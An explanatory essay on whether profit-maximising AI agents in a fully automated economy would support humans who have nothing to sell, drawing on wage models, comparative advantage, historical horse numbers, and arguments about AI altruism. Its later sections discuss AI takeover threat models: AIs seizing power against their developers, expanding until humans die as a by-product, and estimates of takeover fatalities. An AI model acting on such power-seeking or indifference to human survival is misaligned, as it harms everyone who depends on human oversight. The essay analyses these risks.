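# Would AI agents that maximise profit keep unproductive humans alive? Altruism, copied minds and legal rights

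## What people could live on if AI agents did the work

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser, a company bank card or a robot arm. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask what people would live on if such agents did nearly all paid work. Part of this is the old question about automation and wages. The newer part concerns agents that also run the firms and decide where the money goes, and that developers have built, or markets have selected, to maximise profit. Some humans in that economy would have nothing to sell. On one view, the agents would give these people nothing. Others reply that a little altruism would be enough to provide for everyone, that the answer changes once minds can copy and edit themselves, or that people with enforceable legal rights would not have to rely on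 altruism.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives a small example of how such an economy might run. One robot asks a second robot to do a job near the second one and offers to pay for its time and energy. Before accepting, the second robot pays a third agent, which has a wider view of where all the robots are, to check whether the price is fair. Agents could also hire, set prices and choose investments. An agent-run mine could then sell copper to an agent-run chip maker, which would sell processors back to the mine. Neither business would need human workers, but it would matter a great deal whether humans still owned them.

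The AI workforce could be large. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its *Economic impact of AI* pages for October 2026 that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support between 33 and 171 million agents at once on the most advanced models, or billions on efficient open ones. The estimate is based on hardware and doesn't show how many jobs those agents could do.

### Having nothing to trade

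The phrase "nothing to trade" covers two different situations. In the first, a person's labour sells for less than subsistence cost, the price of the food, shelter, energy and care that keep the person alive. Such a person is an unproductive human in a narrow economic sense, which has no bearing on what the person's life is worth. Many retired people already live in this situation, some of them very comfortably. In the second, the person also has no shares, land, savings or other property, and hardly anyone survives this without help.

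Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a standard model of production to explain how a healthy adult's labour could become worth less than a bag of groceries. In the model, output is Y = A·L^a·K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Because a is less than 1, the wage falls as L grows, and AI that can do any human job adds to L.

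If a is 0.6, to use a made-up number, and AI multiplies the labour supply by a hundred while capital stays the same, the wage falls to about a sixth of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold and b is 0.4, the wage returns to its old level. But if production also needs land, which investment cannot increase, so that b is only 0.3, the wage falls to about 63 percent of its old level and keeps falling as AI labour and capital multiply further. Better technology can raise wages faster than this effect lowers them for a time, perhaps a long time, and Epoch AI expects that it may. The essay's pessimistic conclusion applies once technology nears its physical limits.

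In an economy of humans only, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers would starve, labour would become scarce and pay would recover. Where AI can replace any worker, wages could fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which could be far below subsistence. Comparative advantage almost guarantees that people could still find jobs, but the model does not guarantee that those jobs would pay enough to buy food. The essay puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at roughly one in three before 2045 and two in three before 2125, figures that its author, an economist, presents as guesses.

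All this assumes that AI can do every essential task, and the problem of unproductive humans arises only under full or nearly full automation. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also considers the case where some essential tasks still require people. In that case, workers move into those tasks, their labour is scarce relative to everything else, and in the long run wages recover much of their former share of income.

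Many people would start out in the second situation. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* reports that about 25 percent of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and that 42 percent held no stock in 2022. Many of the rest hold most of their wealth in a house. A cheap house provides shelter, which directly covers part of the cost of subsistence, but it isn't used to make chips, robots or energy, so its owner should not expect its value to rise with the automated economy the way a share in a robot maker might.

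### Sources of support

Apart from growing their own food, people can support themselves in four ways: by earning wages, by collecting dividends, interest or rent on property or selling it, by receiving transfers that the law requires, such as a state pension or a basic income, or by receiving gifts. A transfer here means any payment made with nothing given in return, so gifts are transfers too, but people can't go to court to claim them.

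Growiec and colleagues put most of this into one line. Leaving taxes out, they write a population's income as

income = (1 − ζ_K)·rK + wH + (1 − ζ_AI)·p·AI + T

The first term is what machines and buildings earn, the second is wages, the third is what AI services earn, and T is transfers. Each ζ is the fraction of the capital or the AI that outsiders own. The authors had both foreign and machine owners in mind, and they note that it makes no difference to people inside the economy which of the two collects the money.

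Full automation shrinks wH to a negligible share of the total. If AI systems also come to own capital alongside humans, ζ_K rises towards 1. This need not make anyone poorer in absolute terms, because a human economy could continue as a shrinking fraction of the whole for as long as the AI systems respect human property. If they stop respecting it, the authors write, they would set human incomes at will, "potentially at zero", and anything they still paid humans would be a gift.

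Suppose that AI has driven the value of all human labour below the cost of subsistence. This could affect three people very differently. The first is a worker with no savings who has moved abroad for a job and has no right to benefits in the country where she lives. The second is a pensioner who lives on a portfolio of shares. The third is a citizen who cannot work and owns nothing, but has a vote.

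| | Wages | Property | Transfers required by law | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with no savings | Some, too little to live on | None | None | Possible |
| Pensioner with shares | None | Dividends, probably rising | Not needed | Possible |
| Citizen with only a vote | None | None | Whatever the state grants and can pay for | Possible |

The pensioner could do extremely well. Suppose her shares bring in $2,000 a year, the economy grows tenfold, and capital's share of all income rises from about a third (Trammell gives a range of 20 to 40 percent for rich countries) to nearly everything. If she keeps the same fraction of the world's capital, her income rises about thirtyfold, to $60,000. She will keep a smaller fraction if she spends her dividends while other owners reinvest theirs, or if the best returns go to private firms that ordinary funds cannot invest in, a trend Trammell thinks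 likely to continue. Growing AI demand for land could also raise the price of her food. Even after these setbacks, she could still be much richer than she is now, but only if the legal system continues to treat the shares as hers.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, are about as optimistic as anyone on these questions. They write for Mechanize, a company whose stated goal is to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They expect small holdings of capital to fund a comfortable retirement for most families. For people in the citizen's position, they point to social spending, which in developed countries has risen over a century from under 10 percent of national income to between 15 and 35 percent. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay each adult over $150,000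 a year.

The arithmetic is less doubtful than the conditions it depends on. Tax revenue rises with output only if the state can tax whoever holds the new wealth, and a citizen's vote matters only while the state answers to voters.

Barnett and colleagues compare full automation to Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94 percent of the workforce and citizens, the other 6 percent, receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. AI agents would do the migrants' work, and humans would be in the citizens' position. The comparison holds only if humans still have a state that pays them, as Qatari citizens do. The worker in the table is a migrant herself, so full automation would take her job without making her a citizen. Barnett and colleagues concede that people with nothing but wages might "perhaps even starve", though they think the risk is quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

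The table lists gifts as "possible" in every row, and they are the only entry that could make up the difference for the worker. Whether anyone would give them depends on who holds the surplus and what they want.

### What "profit-maximising" can mean

A profit-maximising agent, whatever its motive, chooses the option it expects to add most to its own or its firm's net wealth. Philosophers call something a final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and an instrumental value if the agent wants it only as a means to something else. For most people, money is an instrumental value and freedom from pain is a final one. An AI agent might value profit in either way, or might pursue it because a human told it to.

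Take a freight company that an AI agent manages, and suppose it has earned $10 million this year beyond all its costs.

If profit is the agent's only final value, it will invest the $10 million in trucks, chips or land, whichever it expects to bring the highest return, and do the same with next year's surplus. The agent will pay a person when the payment brings in more than it costs. It might hire a useful driver, sponsor a soup kitchen that attracts customers, or pay a tax because the penalty for evading it would be larger. A gift that brings nothing back is a loss to the agent, which always prefers more wealth, however much it already has.

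If the agent pursues profit because a human owner ordered it to, it may bargain just as hard and cut costs just as fast, but the $10 million belongs to the owner. The owner can buy a yacht, fund the soup kitchen for its own sake, or pay dividends, some of which will reach the pensioner. This arrangement may not last. Growiec and colleagues note that managers under pressure to win market share and raise profits might voluntarily give the AI control of the proceeds.

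The agent might also make money to pay for some other goal, such as sequencing the genome of every living species. It would then spend its surplus on sequencing machines. Hungry people get part of the surplus if the agent also cares about them, even slightly, but otherwise they get nothing, however little it values profit for its own sake. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a reason to expect many agents of this type: whatever an AI wants to achieve, it will need money, energy and above all computing power, since it cannot run without it. The paper also proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that AIs would run and humans would own. This would combine two of these cases, because a human would hold title to the company while its AI managers guarded its resources for their own purposes.

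While the freight company is still growing, an observer might be unable to tell which kind of agent is in charge, because all of them would save and reinvest. The difference shows when the money gets spent. Much of the dispute over whether AI agents would support unproductive humans therefore depends on which kind of agent a writer has assumed. An agent whose only final value is profit would, by definition, never make a pure gift. The agent with the genome project might or might not, depending on its other goals. If a human owner gives the orders, the answer depends mostly on the owner.

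### How far AI agents trade today

AI agents already trade, hire and manage, though on a small scale and often as an experiment. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let copies of its Claude model buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents negotiated 186 deals in ordinary language, worth just over $4,000 in total, without a human approving any of them. The employees received the goods and the money. One participant let her agent buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls, which the staff keep in the office on Claude's behalf. Anthropic adds that the legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf do not exist yet.

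Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco. According to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, Luna's only instruction was to turn the $100,000 into a profitable business, and after four months the shop was down $62,000. Luna hires staff, and in August 2026 it fired a worker. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that this agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove.

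Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market". The claim to operate it is fair, but Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and supplied the money, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is also the staff's formal employer and guarantees their pay. The $62,000 loss falls on Andon Labs, which would also have kept any profit. Luna's goal of making a profit is thus an order from its owner, and even the owners want profit for the sake of something else. The founders told Observer that they were running the shop to find out what an AI manager can and cannot do.

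## The case that profit-maximising agents would give nothing

Andon Labs could tell Luna tomorrow to give away its stock. The case that AI agents would leave unproductive humans with nothing concerns a different agent, one that wants profit for its own sake and answers to nobody who wants anything else. It runs as follows:

1. An agent whose only final value is profit spends money only where it expects a better return than from any other use of the same money.
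2. Some humans will never bring in as much as it costs to keep them alive.
3. The food, land and energy that these humans need have other uses that pay.
4. So the agent spends nothing on these humans.

A profit-maximising agent could let people die because other investments return more, even if it doesn't dislike anyone. Suppose a year of food, shelter and care costs $5,000 in advance, and the agent's best alternative, perhaps a field of solar panels, returns 10 percent a year. The agent will keep a person alive only if the person brings in more than $5,500. In general, keeping a person is the better investment when v > (1 + r)c, where v is what the person brings in, r is the return on the best alternative and c is the cost of keeping the person.

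Without premise 3, the agent would be indifferent to whether it gave anything away. If it had a warehouse of bread that it could neither sell nor turn into anything else, handing the bread out would not reduce its profit. But land that grows wheat could hold solar panels instead, and the electricity that heats a flat could run computer chips.

This conclusion is only about giving. Whether the agent would also take what people already own depends on what it would lose by stealing, which law and power determine.

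### Two versions of the argument

No company today is as single-minded as premise 1 requires. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, describes how one could become so in his essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he says the writer Nick Land inspired. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It exists to make a profit, but the people involved all want other things too. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and the customer is a mother who wants to drive her child to soccer practice.

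Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that designs better batteries, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each change is a sensible way to raise profit. Next, an automated investment fund takes over the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated firms. By this point, no agent connected with the company has any goal except more output.

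Alexander reduces the finished economy to two firms. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts money or, if the price is low enough, the other's product. The pair can grow only if a robot produces more steel over its lifetime than it takes to build. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot takes one tonne of steel to build and produces two tonnes before it wears out. The number of robots then doubles every generation, and after ten generations one robot has become 1,024. If each robot produces only 0.9 tonnes, the number of robots shrinks to nothing. Neither outcome depends on humans buying steel.

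Alexander says he can't tell whether an economy as complicated as the real one could form a loop like this, and he doesn't predict that it will. He thinks it more likely that a superintelligent system will appear in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone has built an economy around it.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches nearly the same conclusion for a world where humans are still in charge. The title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. The butcher feeds people because they pay him, and the post points out that this is reassuring only for people who can pay. Machines have so far multiplied what workers can do, and "a thousand times zero is zero", so factory owners needed workers, and increasingly needed them to be healthy and literate. AI that replaces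 workers outright would end that need.

In the post's scenario, about 10,000 people own all the AI and robots. They could trade their machines' output with one another and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. Other people could not strike, because nobody would want their labour, and a revolt would face robot soldiers that never change sides out of sympathy. A basic income paid out of the owners' profits would therefore depend on the owners' benevolence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes this in a comment, arguing that states collect taxes by force and citizens can vote.

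The post assumes less than Alexander's essay and reaches a weaker conclusion. An automated company that pursues only growth will not give anything away, but the 10,000 owners are people, and people do give to charity. The post predicts that generous owners will be the exception as long as generosity is unprofitable. That is plausible, but when so few people own everything, a few generous owners could feed many people.

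### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to doubt that anyone has nothing to offer. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than anyone else does. A person can have one even if they are worse than a machine at every job, and so can gain from trading with the machine's owner.

Suppose a robot costs $1 an hour to run, and in that hour can make either 1,000 circuit boards or 100 chairs. A human can make one board or one chair an hour. The robot gives up ten boards for every chair it makes, while the human gives up only one, so the human has the comparative advantage in chairs. If 100 people switch from boards to chairs for an hour, the robot can switch from chairs to boards, and the world has 900 more boards and as many chairs as before. At any price between one and ten boards per chair, both sides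 do better than without trade.

In money terms, the robot makes a chair for $0.01, so nobody will pay a human more than that for one. A board costs $0.001. A woman who switches from making boards to making chairs can therefore raise her pay tenfold, from $0.001 to $0.01 an hour. But if she needs $10 a day to stay alive and can work ten hours, she has to earn $1 an hour. Even after specialising according to the theory, she earns 99 cents an hour less than she needs.

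Food also becoming cheaper would help her, but the cost of everything she needs would have to fall to a hundredth of its old level. Robots can build more robots to make chairs, but they can't make more farmland, which is why land mattered so much in Epoch AI's model of falling wages.

The weak point in this example is the assumption that anyone can buy another hour of robot work for $1. An article at Econlib, an economics website, gives a more hopeful version, in which computing power is scarce. In the time a computer would spend on a radiologist's difficult cases, it could read thousands of routine scans, so it makes sense to leave the difficult cases to the radiologist. Similarly, if an hour of robot work could earn $200 elsewhere, each chair the robot made would cost $2 in lost earnings. The chair maker could then charge almost $2 an hour and live on it.

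But if an hour of robot work costs $1 to supply and sells for $200, investors have a strong reason to build more robots, and the price will fall as they do. The chair maker earns a living only while something keeps robots scarce. If the bottleneck is skilled engineering, the scarcity might last for decades. If it is energy or land, the same shortage is likely to make her food more expensive. The article's author accepts that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade, and the chair maker's share is too small to feed her.

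### The fate of Britain's horses

The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2006). By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had taken over much of the pulling and ploughing, fewer than 2 million were left. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all of these horses could have stayed in work, but it "did not pay their feed", let alone the cost of breeding replacements. For people too, he argues, economic theory suggests that there can always be a job for everyone, but it gives "no assurance on what the actual level of wages will be".

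The horse figures are fairly accurate, although they seem to be for Great Britain rather than England. A minister told the UK Parliament (1929) that a Board of Trade census had found 1,892,205 horses in Great Britain in 1924. By 1936 the number had fallen further, to about 1,150,000 excluding army horses, according to an estimate another minister gave the UK Parliament (1938).

The figure for 1901 is less certain. The National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War* also gives more than 3 million for Britain, but the farm census reproduced in A Vision of Britain through Time's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* has only about 1.5 million for that year. More than half of Clark's horses must therefore have been outside that census, in towns, mines and elsewhere. His source for the passage is an article by the historian F. M. L. Thompson.

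Given the timing, war may have played a part in the fall in horse numbers, as well as engines. Ministers' figures in the records of the UK Parliament show 2,079,122 horses in 1917 and almost the same number in 1920, so if the estimate for 1901 is right, most of the fall had happened by 1917. The government ordered the 1917 count under its wartime powers, and The National Archives' *Horse census* explains that the returns made it easy for the army to requisition suitable animals.

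Clark's point about breeding has good support. *The agricultural output of England and Wales 1925*, an official report, shows that the number of horses working on farms fell by only 6 percent between 1921 and 1925, while the number of unbroken horses, most of them too young to work, fell by 40 percent. Farmers kept using the horses they had but were already breeding far fewer.

Horse numbers roughly tripled between 1811 and 1901, while steam engines and railways spread across the country. Railways took over long journeys, but horses still carried goods to and from the station. By 1900 there were ninety years of evidence that machines create work for horses, yet within a few years machines were replacing them. The long rise in human wages since the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence about AI for the same reason.

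Clark argues that humans have so far avoided the horses' fate because they are good at handling objects and at dealing with other people, which is useful in selling things. Machines in 2006 were poor substitutes for both abilities. He warned that cheaper computing could one day remove these advantages, and that displaced workers would then have to live on "the charity of their fellow citizens".

Horses also had no savings and no vote. Their owners paid for their feed, and an owner who wanted only their work stopped paying when the work was no longer worth the price of the feed. Some owners liked horses and kept feeding them. A human with shares or a pension can buy her own food, so the comparison best fits someone like the migrant worker with no savings and no claim on a state.

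### Whether firms need human customers

Alexander considers an objection to his own story, that an economy without human customers would have no point and firms would therefore have to keep people supplied with money. On this argument, the first companies sold things to humans, the next ones sold things to those companies, and so on, so every company exists because a human somewhere wanted something. The same applies to ownership. One company can own another, but the chain of shareholders should eventually end in people. Since no human wants an endless exchange of steel for robots, no one should ever pay to set it up.

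Alexander then considers how this could fail. One way is by accident, as when two pricing algorithms reacted to each other and pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Another is drift, since there might be a hundred layers of firms between a mine and the final customer, and each might serve the next slightly badly. To use made-up numbers, if each layer directs 99 percent of its effort to what the next layer needs, about 37 percent of the mine's effort still benefits the customer. At 95 percent per layer, less than 1 percent does. Alexander's own example of drift is a proposal to put floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders can exploit tiny delays in market signals. He isn't sure which human need that would meet.

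Third, the owner might not be human. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated fund to support mathematical research for ever. He isn't very worried about it, because a fund with 0.1 percent of the money would have only 0.1 percent of the influence. But that share could grow. If the fund's wealth grew at 10 percent a year while human wealth grew at 7 percent, because humans spend some of their income on living, the fund would be as rich as all humans combined in about 250 years. An agent that maximised only profit could grow even faster, because it would have no research to pay for.

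For the economy to run entirely on trade between agents' businesses, agents would have to own the surplus, or control it so firmly that its human owners no longer mattered, and they would have to prefer reinvesting it. Human customers would then be unnecessary, because a chip maker could earn its revenue from other businesses, such as a mine that orders processors.

A bigger problem is that the objection doesn't help unproductive humans even if it succeeds. One reader of *Ascended Economy?* commented that even if AI made nearly everyone obsolete, a few million extremely rich humans would still be around to buy things. Their spending would give firms customers but do nothing for people who have no money.

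An agent would also lose money by giving unproductive humans cash to shop with. Suppose it gives a man $100 and he spends all of it in the agent's own shop, on goods that cost $60 to make. The agent gets its $100 back but no longer has the goods, so it is $60 worse off. If he spends the money at a competitor's shop, the agent loses the full $100.

### Curiosities, data and insurance

It might be worth paying people for something other than ordinary work. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) considers the common claim that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. She thinks ants would be good trading partners because they could clean inside pipes, look for leaks in walls or chase other insects off crops. She estimates that a colony of a million ants would eat about $3 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean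 for about $5, much less than a human cleaner would charge. We don't hire them because we can't explain the job or agree on the pay.

We can't make deals with ants because we can't talk to them, but AI systems can talk to us. Grace also notes that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants could understand the deal, many homeowners would leave honey in the garden in return for the ants staying out of the kitchen. An AI agent that wanted to build on inhabited land might likewise pay the inhabitants to move.

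Grace grants that ants can do things we can't, and that there may come a time when humans can't do anything AI can't. A human cleaner would then be competing with a machine that does the work for less than the price of his lunch. An agent might pay humans to move off land it wants, but no more than the cheapest other way of getting the land would cost. A tenant with no right to stay can't ask for much, and she can be paid to leave only once.

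The same reader of Alexander's essay argued that an AI able to improve itself would have to be curious, and so would prefer to keep humans around. But an agent whose only final value is profit would pay for knowledge only as long as the knowledge earned money, and it wouldn't need eight billion people to learn about human beings. An agent that found people interesting for their own sake might keep many more of them, but it would have a final value besides profit, so the argument that profit-maximising agents would give nothing wouldn't apply to it.

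*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests that people might earn money by supplying data about human values, such as rating short statements as good or bad. Developers would use the ratings to keep AI systems in line with what humans want. The paper calls this unglamorous but "a living", though for most people it probably wouldn't be. In an opinion poll, a random sample of 1,000 people gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a million people reduce it to about 0.1. The extra 999,000 respondents improve the answer by less than 3 points, so there is little reason to pay each of them enough to live on. Values data could be more complicated than a yes-or-no poll, and developers might want many more people. But demand for the data also depends on somebody wanting AI to follow human values. A purely profit-maximising agent would buy the ratings only to please human customers or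 regulators.

An agent might also keep humans as insurance, in case something like a solar storm or a computer virus disabled its machines and someone had to restart the power stations. If it put the chance of such a disaster at one in 10,000 a year and expected to lose $1 trillion if one struck and no humans could help, it should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on keeping them. At $5,000 per person a year, that would support 20,000 people. The example is invented and its assumptions are generous, since spare machines in a shielded bunker might do the job more cheaply.

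These reasons might persuade a profit-maximising agent to support some people, but they are much weaker as reasons to support everyone. The agent decides about each additional person separately, and the thousandth rater or power-station engineer is worth far more to it than the billionth.

### What the argument proves

An agent whose only final value is profit would, almost by definition, give unproductive humans nothing, provided that the premises about humans and resources are true. Those premises might be false. If some essential task continues to need people, as in one case that Growiec and colleagues consider, few healthy adults will be unproductive. If AI can do everything cheaply and in any quantity, trade, the need for customers and curiosity may still give agents reason to keep some people alive, but the rest will get nothing.

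The conclusion does not follow for an agent that pursues profit on a human owner's orders, since the owner can still give the money away. But much depends on exactly what goal the agent has learned. Alexander imagines an automated company that maximises shareholder value and would destroy South America if this raised the value, even though many of its shareholders would die. The company nominally has human owners, but it behaves like an agent that pursues only profit, because its goal is to raise a number whether or not anyone survives to enjoy the money.

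The conclusion also does not follow for an agent that earns money to fund some other goal, such as the genome project, but cares slightly whether people starve. Competition might remove such agents, but that is a separate question. If they survive, how much they give unproductive humans depends on how much they value preventing starvation relative to everything else they could buy.

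## The case that a little altruism would be enough

An agent that cares only slightly whether people starve might still feed everyone, if it is rich enough. The food, shelter and care a person needs cost roughly the same however large the economy becomes, so supporting everyone takes a smaller share of output as output grows. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that wants only profit, but it might apply to the agent with the genome project.

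### What it would cost to support everyone

StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026, so giving everyone $10,000 a year would cost about $83 trillion. That is about two thirds of the year's world output, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects at about $126 trillion at market exchange rates.

| World output | Share at market rates | Share at purchasing power parity | Share at market rates if land rents rise with output |
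|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 66% | 37% | 66% |
| Ten times today's | 6.6% | 3.7% | 18% |
| A hundred times today's | 0.66% | 0.37% | 14% |

Purchasing power parity values a haircut or a loaf of bread at the same price in every country, which raises world output to about $223 trillion. It is the fairer measure if the aim is to give everyone what $10,000 buys in the United States. Either way, paying for everyone would cost more than is needed, because some people, such as the pensioner with shares, can support themselves.

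The figures for rising rents show what happens if the cost doesn't stay fixed. If $2,000 of the $10,000 pays for the land under farms and houses, and rents rise in step with output because AI firms want the same land, the bill never falls below 13 percent of output, however rich the world gets. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, since robots could build upwards or grow food in stacked greenhouses, but it shows how much the argument depends on land and energy staying cheap.

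If AI makes people unproductive before output has grown much, they will need support while it is still expensive. At the 3.1 percent growth that the IMF projects for 2026, output would take about 150 years to grow a hundredfold. At 30 percent a year, it would take about 18 years.

### How much an agent would have to care

Let x be the money an agent spends on its own projects, and s the fraction of humanity it supports, from 0 for nobody to 1 for everybody. One simple way to write down what the agent wants is

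U = ln(x) + w·s

where w is the weight it puts on human welfare. The logarithm means that each doubling of the project budget is worth the same to the agent, so an extra trillion dollars matters less the richer it gets. If supporting everyone takes a fraction f of its money, the agent loses −ln(1 − f), which is close to f when f is small, and gains w. Roughly speaking, it supports everyone once f falls below w.

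Suppose w is 0.01 and the agent controls the whole economy. At ten times today's output, the agent would lose 0.068 and gain 0.01 by supporting everyone, so it gives nothing. At a hundred times today's output, with w unchanged, it would lose only 0.0066 for the same gain, so it supports everyone.

Now suppose that every extra dollar for its own projects is worth as much to the agent as the last one:

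U = x + v·s

Here v is the most the agent would pay to support all of humanity. If v is $50 trillion, or about $6,000 a head, the agent will not pay $83 trillion however rich it becomes, because a richer agent has just as much use for each dollar. It would pay only if the cost of support fell to $50 trillion or less.

An agent might still pay for part of what people need if the first units of help are cheap. Suppose $2,000 a year buys a person food and a bunk, and another $8,000 buys privacy, medicine and a garden. If the agent values the person's bare survival at $5,000 and the comforts at $1,000, it will pay only for the food and the bunk.

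An agent trained to maximise profit, with a little concern for humans, probably resembles the second formula more than the first, because each extra dollar of profit counts as much as the last. The genome agent could be more generous than either formula suggests. Once it has sequenced every species, it may have nothing else to buy, and even a minute concern for humans would then lead it to spend the rest of its money on them. But it might instead sequence every species again to catch errors.

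### Christiano's argument for a little kindness

Paul Christiano, who disputed the gloomy conclusion of *The benevolence of the butcher*, has also argued that powerful AIs might well keep a little kindness, meaning that they would care whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. Humans are the only very intelligent minds that anyone has observed, and they have some of this kindness. Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures, and he finds it strange to be confident that AIs would care a million times less.

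His argument does not require anyone to succeed in making AI kind. Human preferences are a jumble, and he expects an AI's to be one too. The more things a mind wants, the more likely it is that at least one of them involves other creatures' wishes. An agent faces almost no competitive pressure to drop a motive that uses a trillionth of its resources. Developers also train AI systems on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward the systems for behaving kindly.

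Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks kindness depends on particular accidents of human history. For example, early humans needed to trade favours and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. He thinks machine learning is very unlikely to repeat these accidents. Christiano answers that kindness looks less like a fluke when it has many separate causes. Other minds would lack some of these causes but have others of their own, such as training to please people. This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky's near certainty, but it doesn't show that kindness is likely, because humans are a single example and nobody knows how much an AI's motives resemble theirs.

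Christiano himself has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 percent, partly because of war and rapid industrialisation.

The fractions in this debate are also much too small to support everyone if the economy is confined to Earth. If world output grew a hundredfold, a millionth of it would be $12.6 billion a year, or about $1.50 per person. For a millionth of output to provide everyone with $10,000 a year, output would have to be about 660,000 times today's level. Giving so small a share could support everyone only if AIs gained access to resources far beyond Earth's or the cost of keeping people alive fell drastically.

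### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt considers what AIs with those resources might do. He assumes that AIs have seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, a harsher setting than an economy where property law still works. If the AIs didn't care about humans and nobody paid them to keep humans alive, he expects their factories would eventually kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

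To spare people, the AIs would mainly have to slow their expansion while they built shelters and moved everyone in. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that the delay would lose the AIs less than a billionth of the resources they will eventually use, which span many galaxies. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that they would be motivated to give up at least a small share of their resources to spare people, and about a 70 percent chance that they would have this motivation and it would be enough.

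In the comments, Greenblatt attributes only about 40 percent of that motivation to the AIs' own kindness. He attributes the other 60 percent to trade, for example with aliens who might one day compensate the AIs for keeping humans alive. He puts the chance that AIs would be kind enough at roughly 50 percent, while one reader puts the chance that they would acquire such a preference from training at 1 percent. Neither estimate comes from data, and the wide gap between them reflects how uncertain the question is.

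Greenblatt describes three ways in which a small motivation could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing one another, so that whichever stopped to build shelters would lose a substantial part of its resources. Or an AI might never get round to helping. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main business, even when they would take little effort. For example, a shipping company would probably spend nothing on sparrows even if all its directors sincerely wished them well.

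The sharpest disagreement is about what "slight" caring means. One reader in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* imagines a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than setting aside 1 percent for apples. Similarly, saving Earth might mean giving up only one galaxy out of a billion, but a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, and an AI that wanted stars would want those too. This shopper has the second of the two utility functions above, in which every extra dollar counts as much as the last.

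Greenblatt replies that he has a different kind of caring in mind, closer to the first function, in which an AI will actually give up a billionth of what it has, even after learning that it is extremely rich. He says that even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an additional galaxy. Another reader objects that this is human scope insensitivity, the habit of giving large numbers too little weight, which a superintelligent AI probably wouldn't share. Greenblatt concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, but he doubts that every advanced mind would be like that. An AI trained to raise a single number, such as net wealth, is more likely than most to be like that.

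### Yudkowsky's billionaire

Yudkowsky rejects a simpler version of the optimistic case, in which superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large that they wouldn't need it. His argument appears in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

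He imagines AIs that surround the Sun with solar collectors. If they left a hole to let sunlight reach Earth, they would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods businessman, is $77, and Arnault will not send you that money just because he wouldn't miss it.

The arithmetic is right. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR² on a sphere of area 4πd², where R is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun. With a radius of 6,371 km and a distance of 149.6 million km, the disc covers R²/4d² of the sphere, or 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. But the hole would have to follow Earth around its orbit. If the collectors couldn't open and close, the AIs would need to leave a gap along the whole orbit, which would take up R/d of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000. Arnault's bill would then be about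 $7 million.

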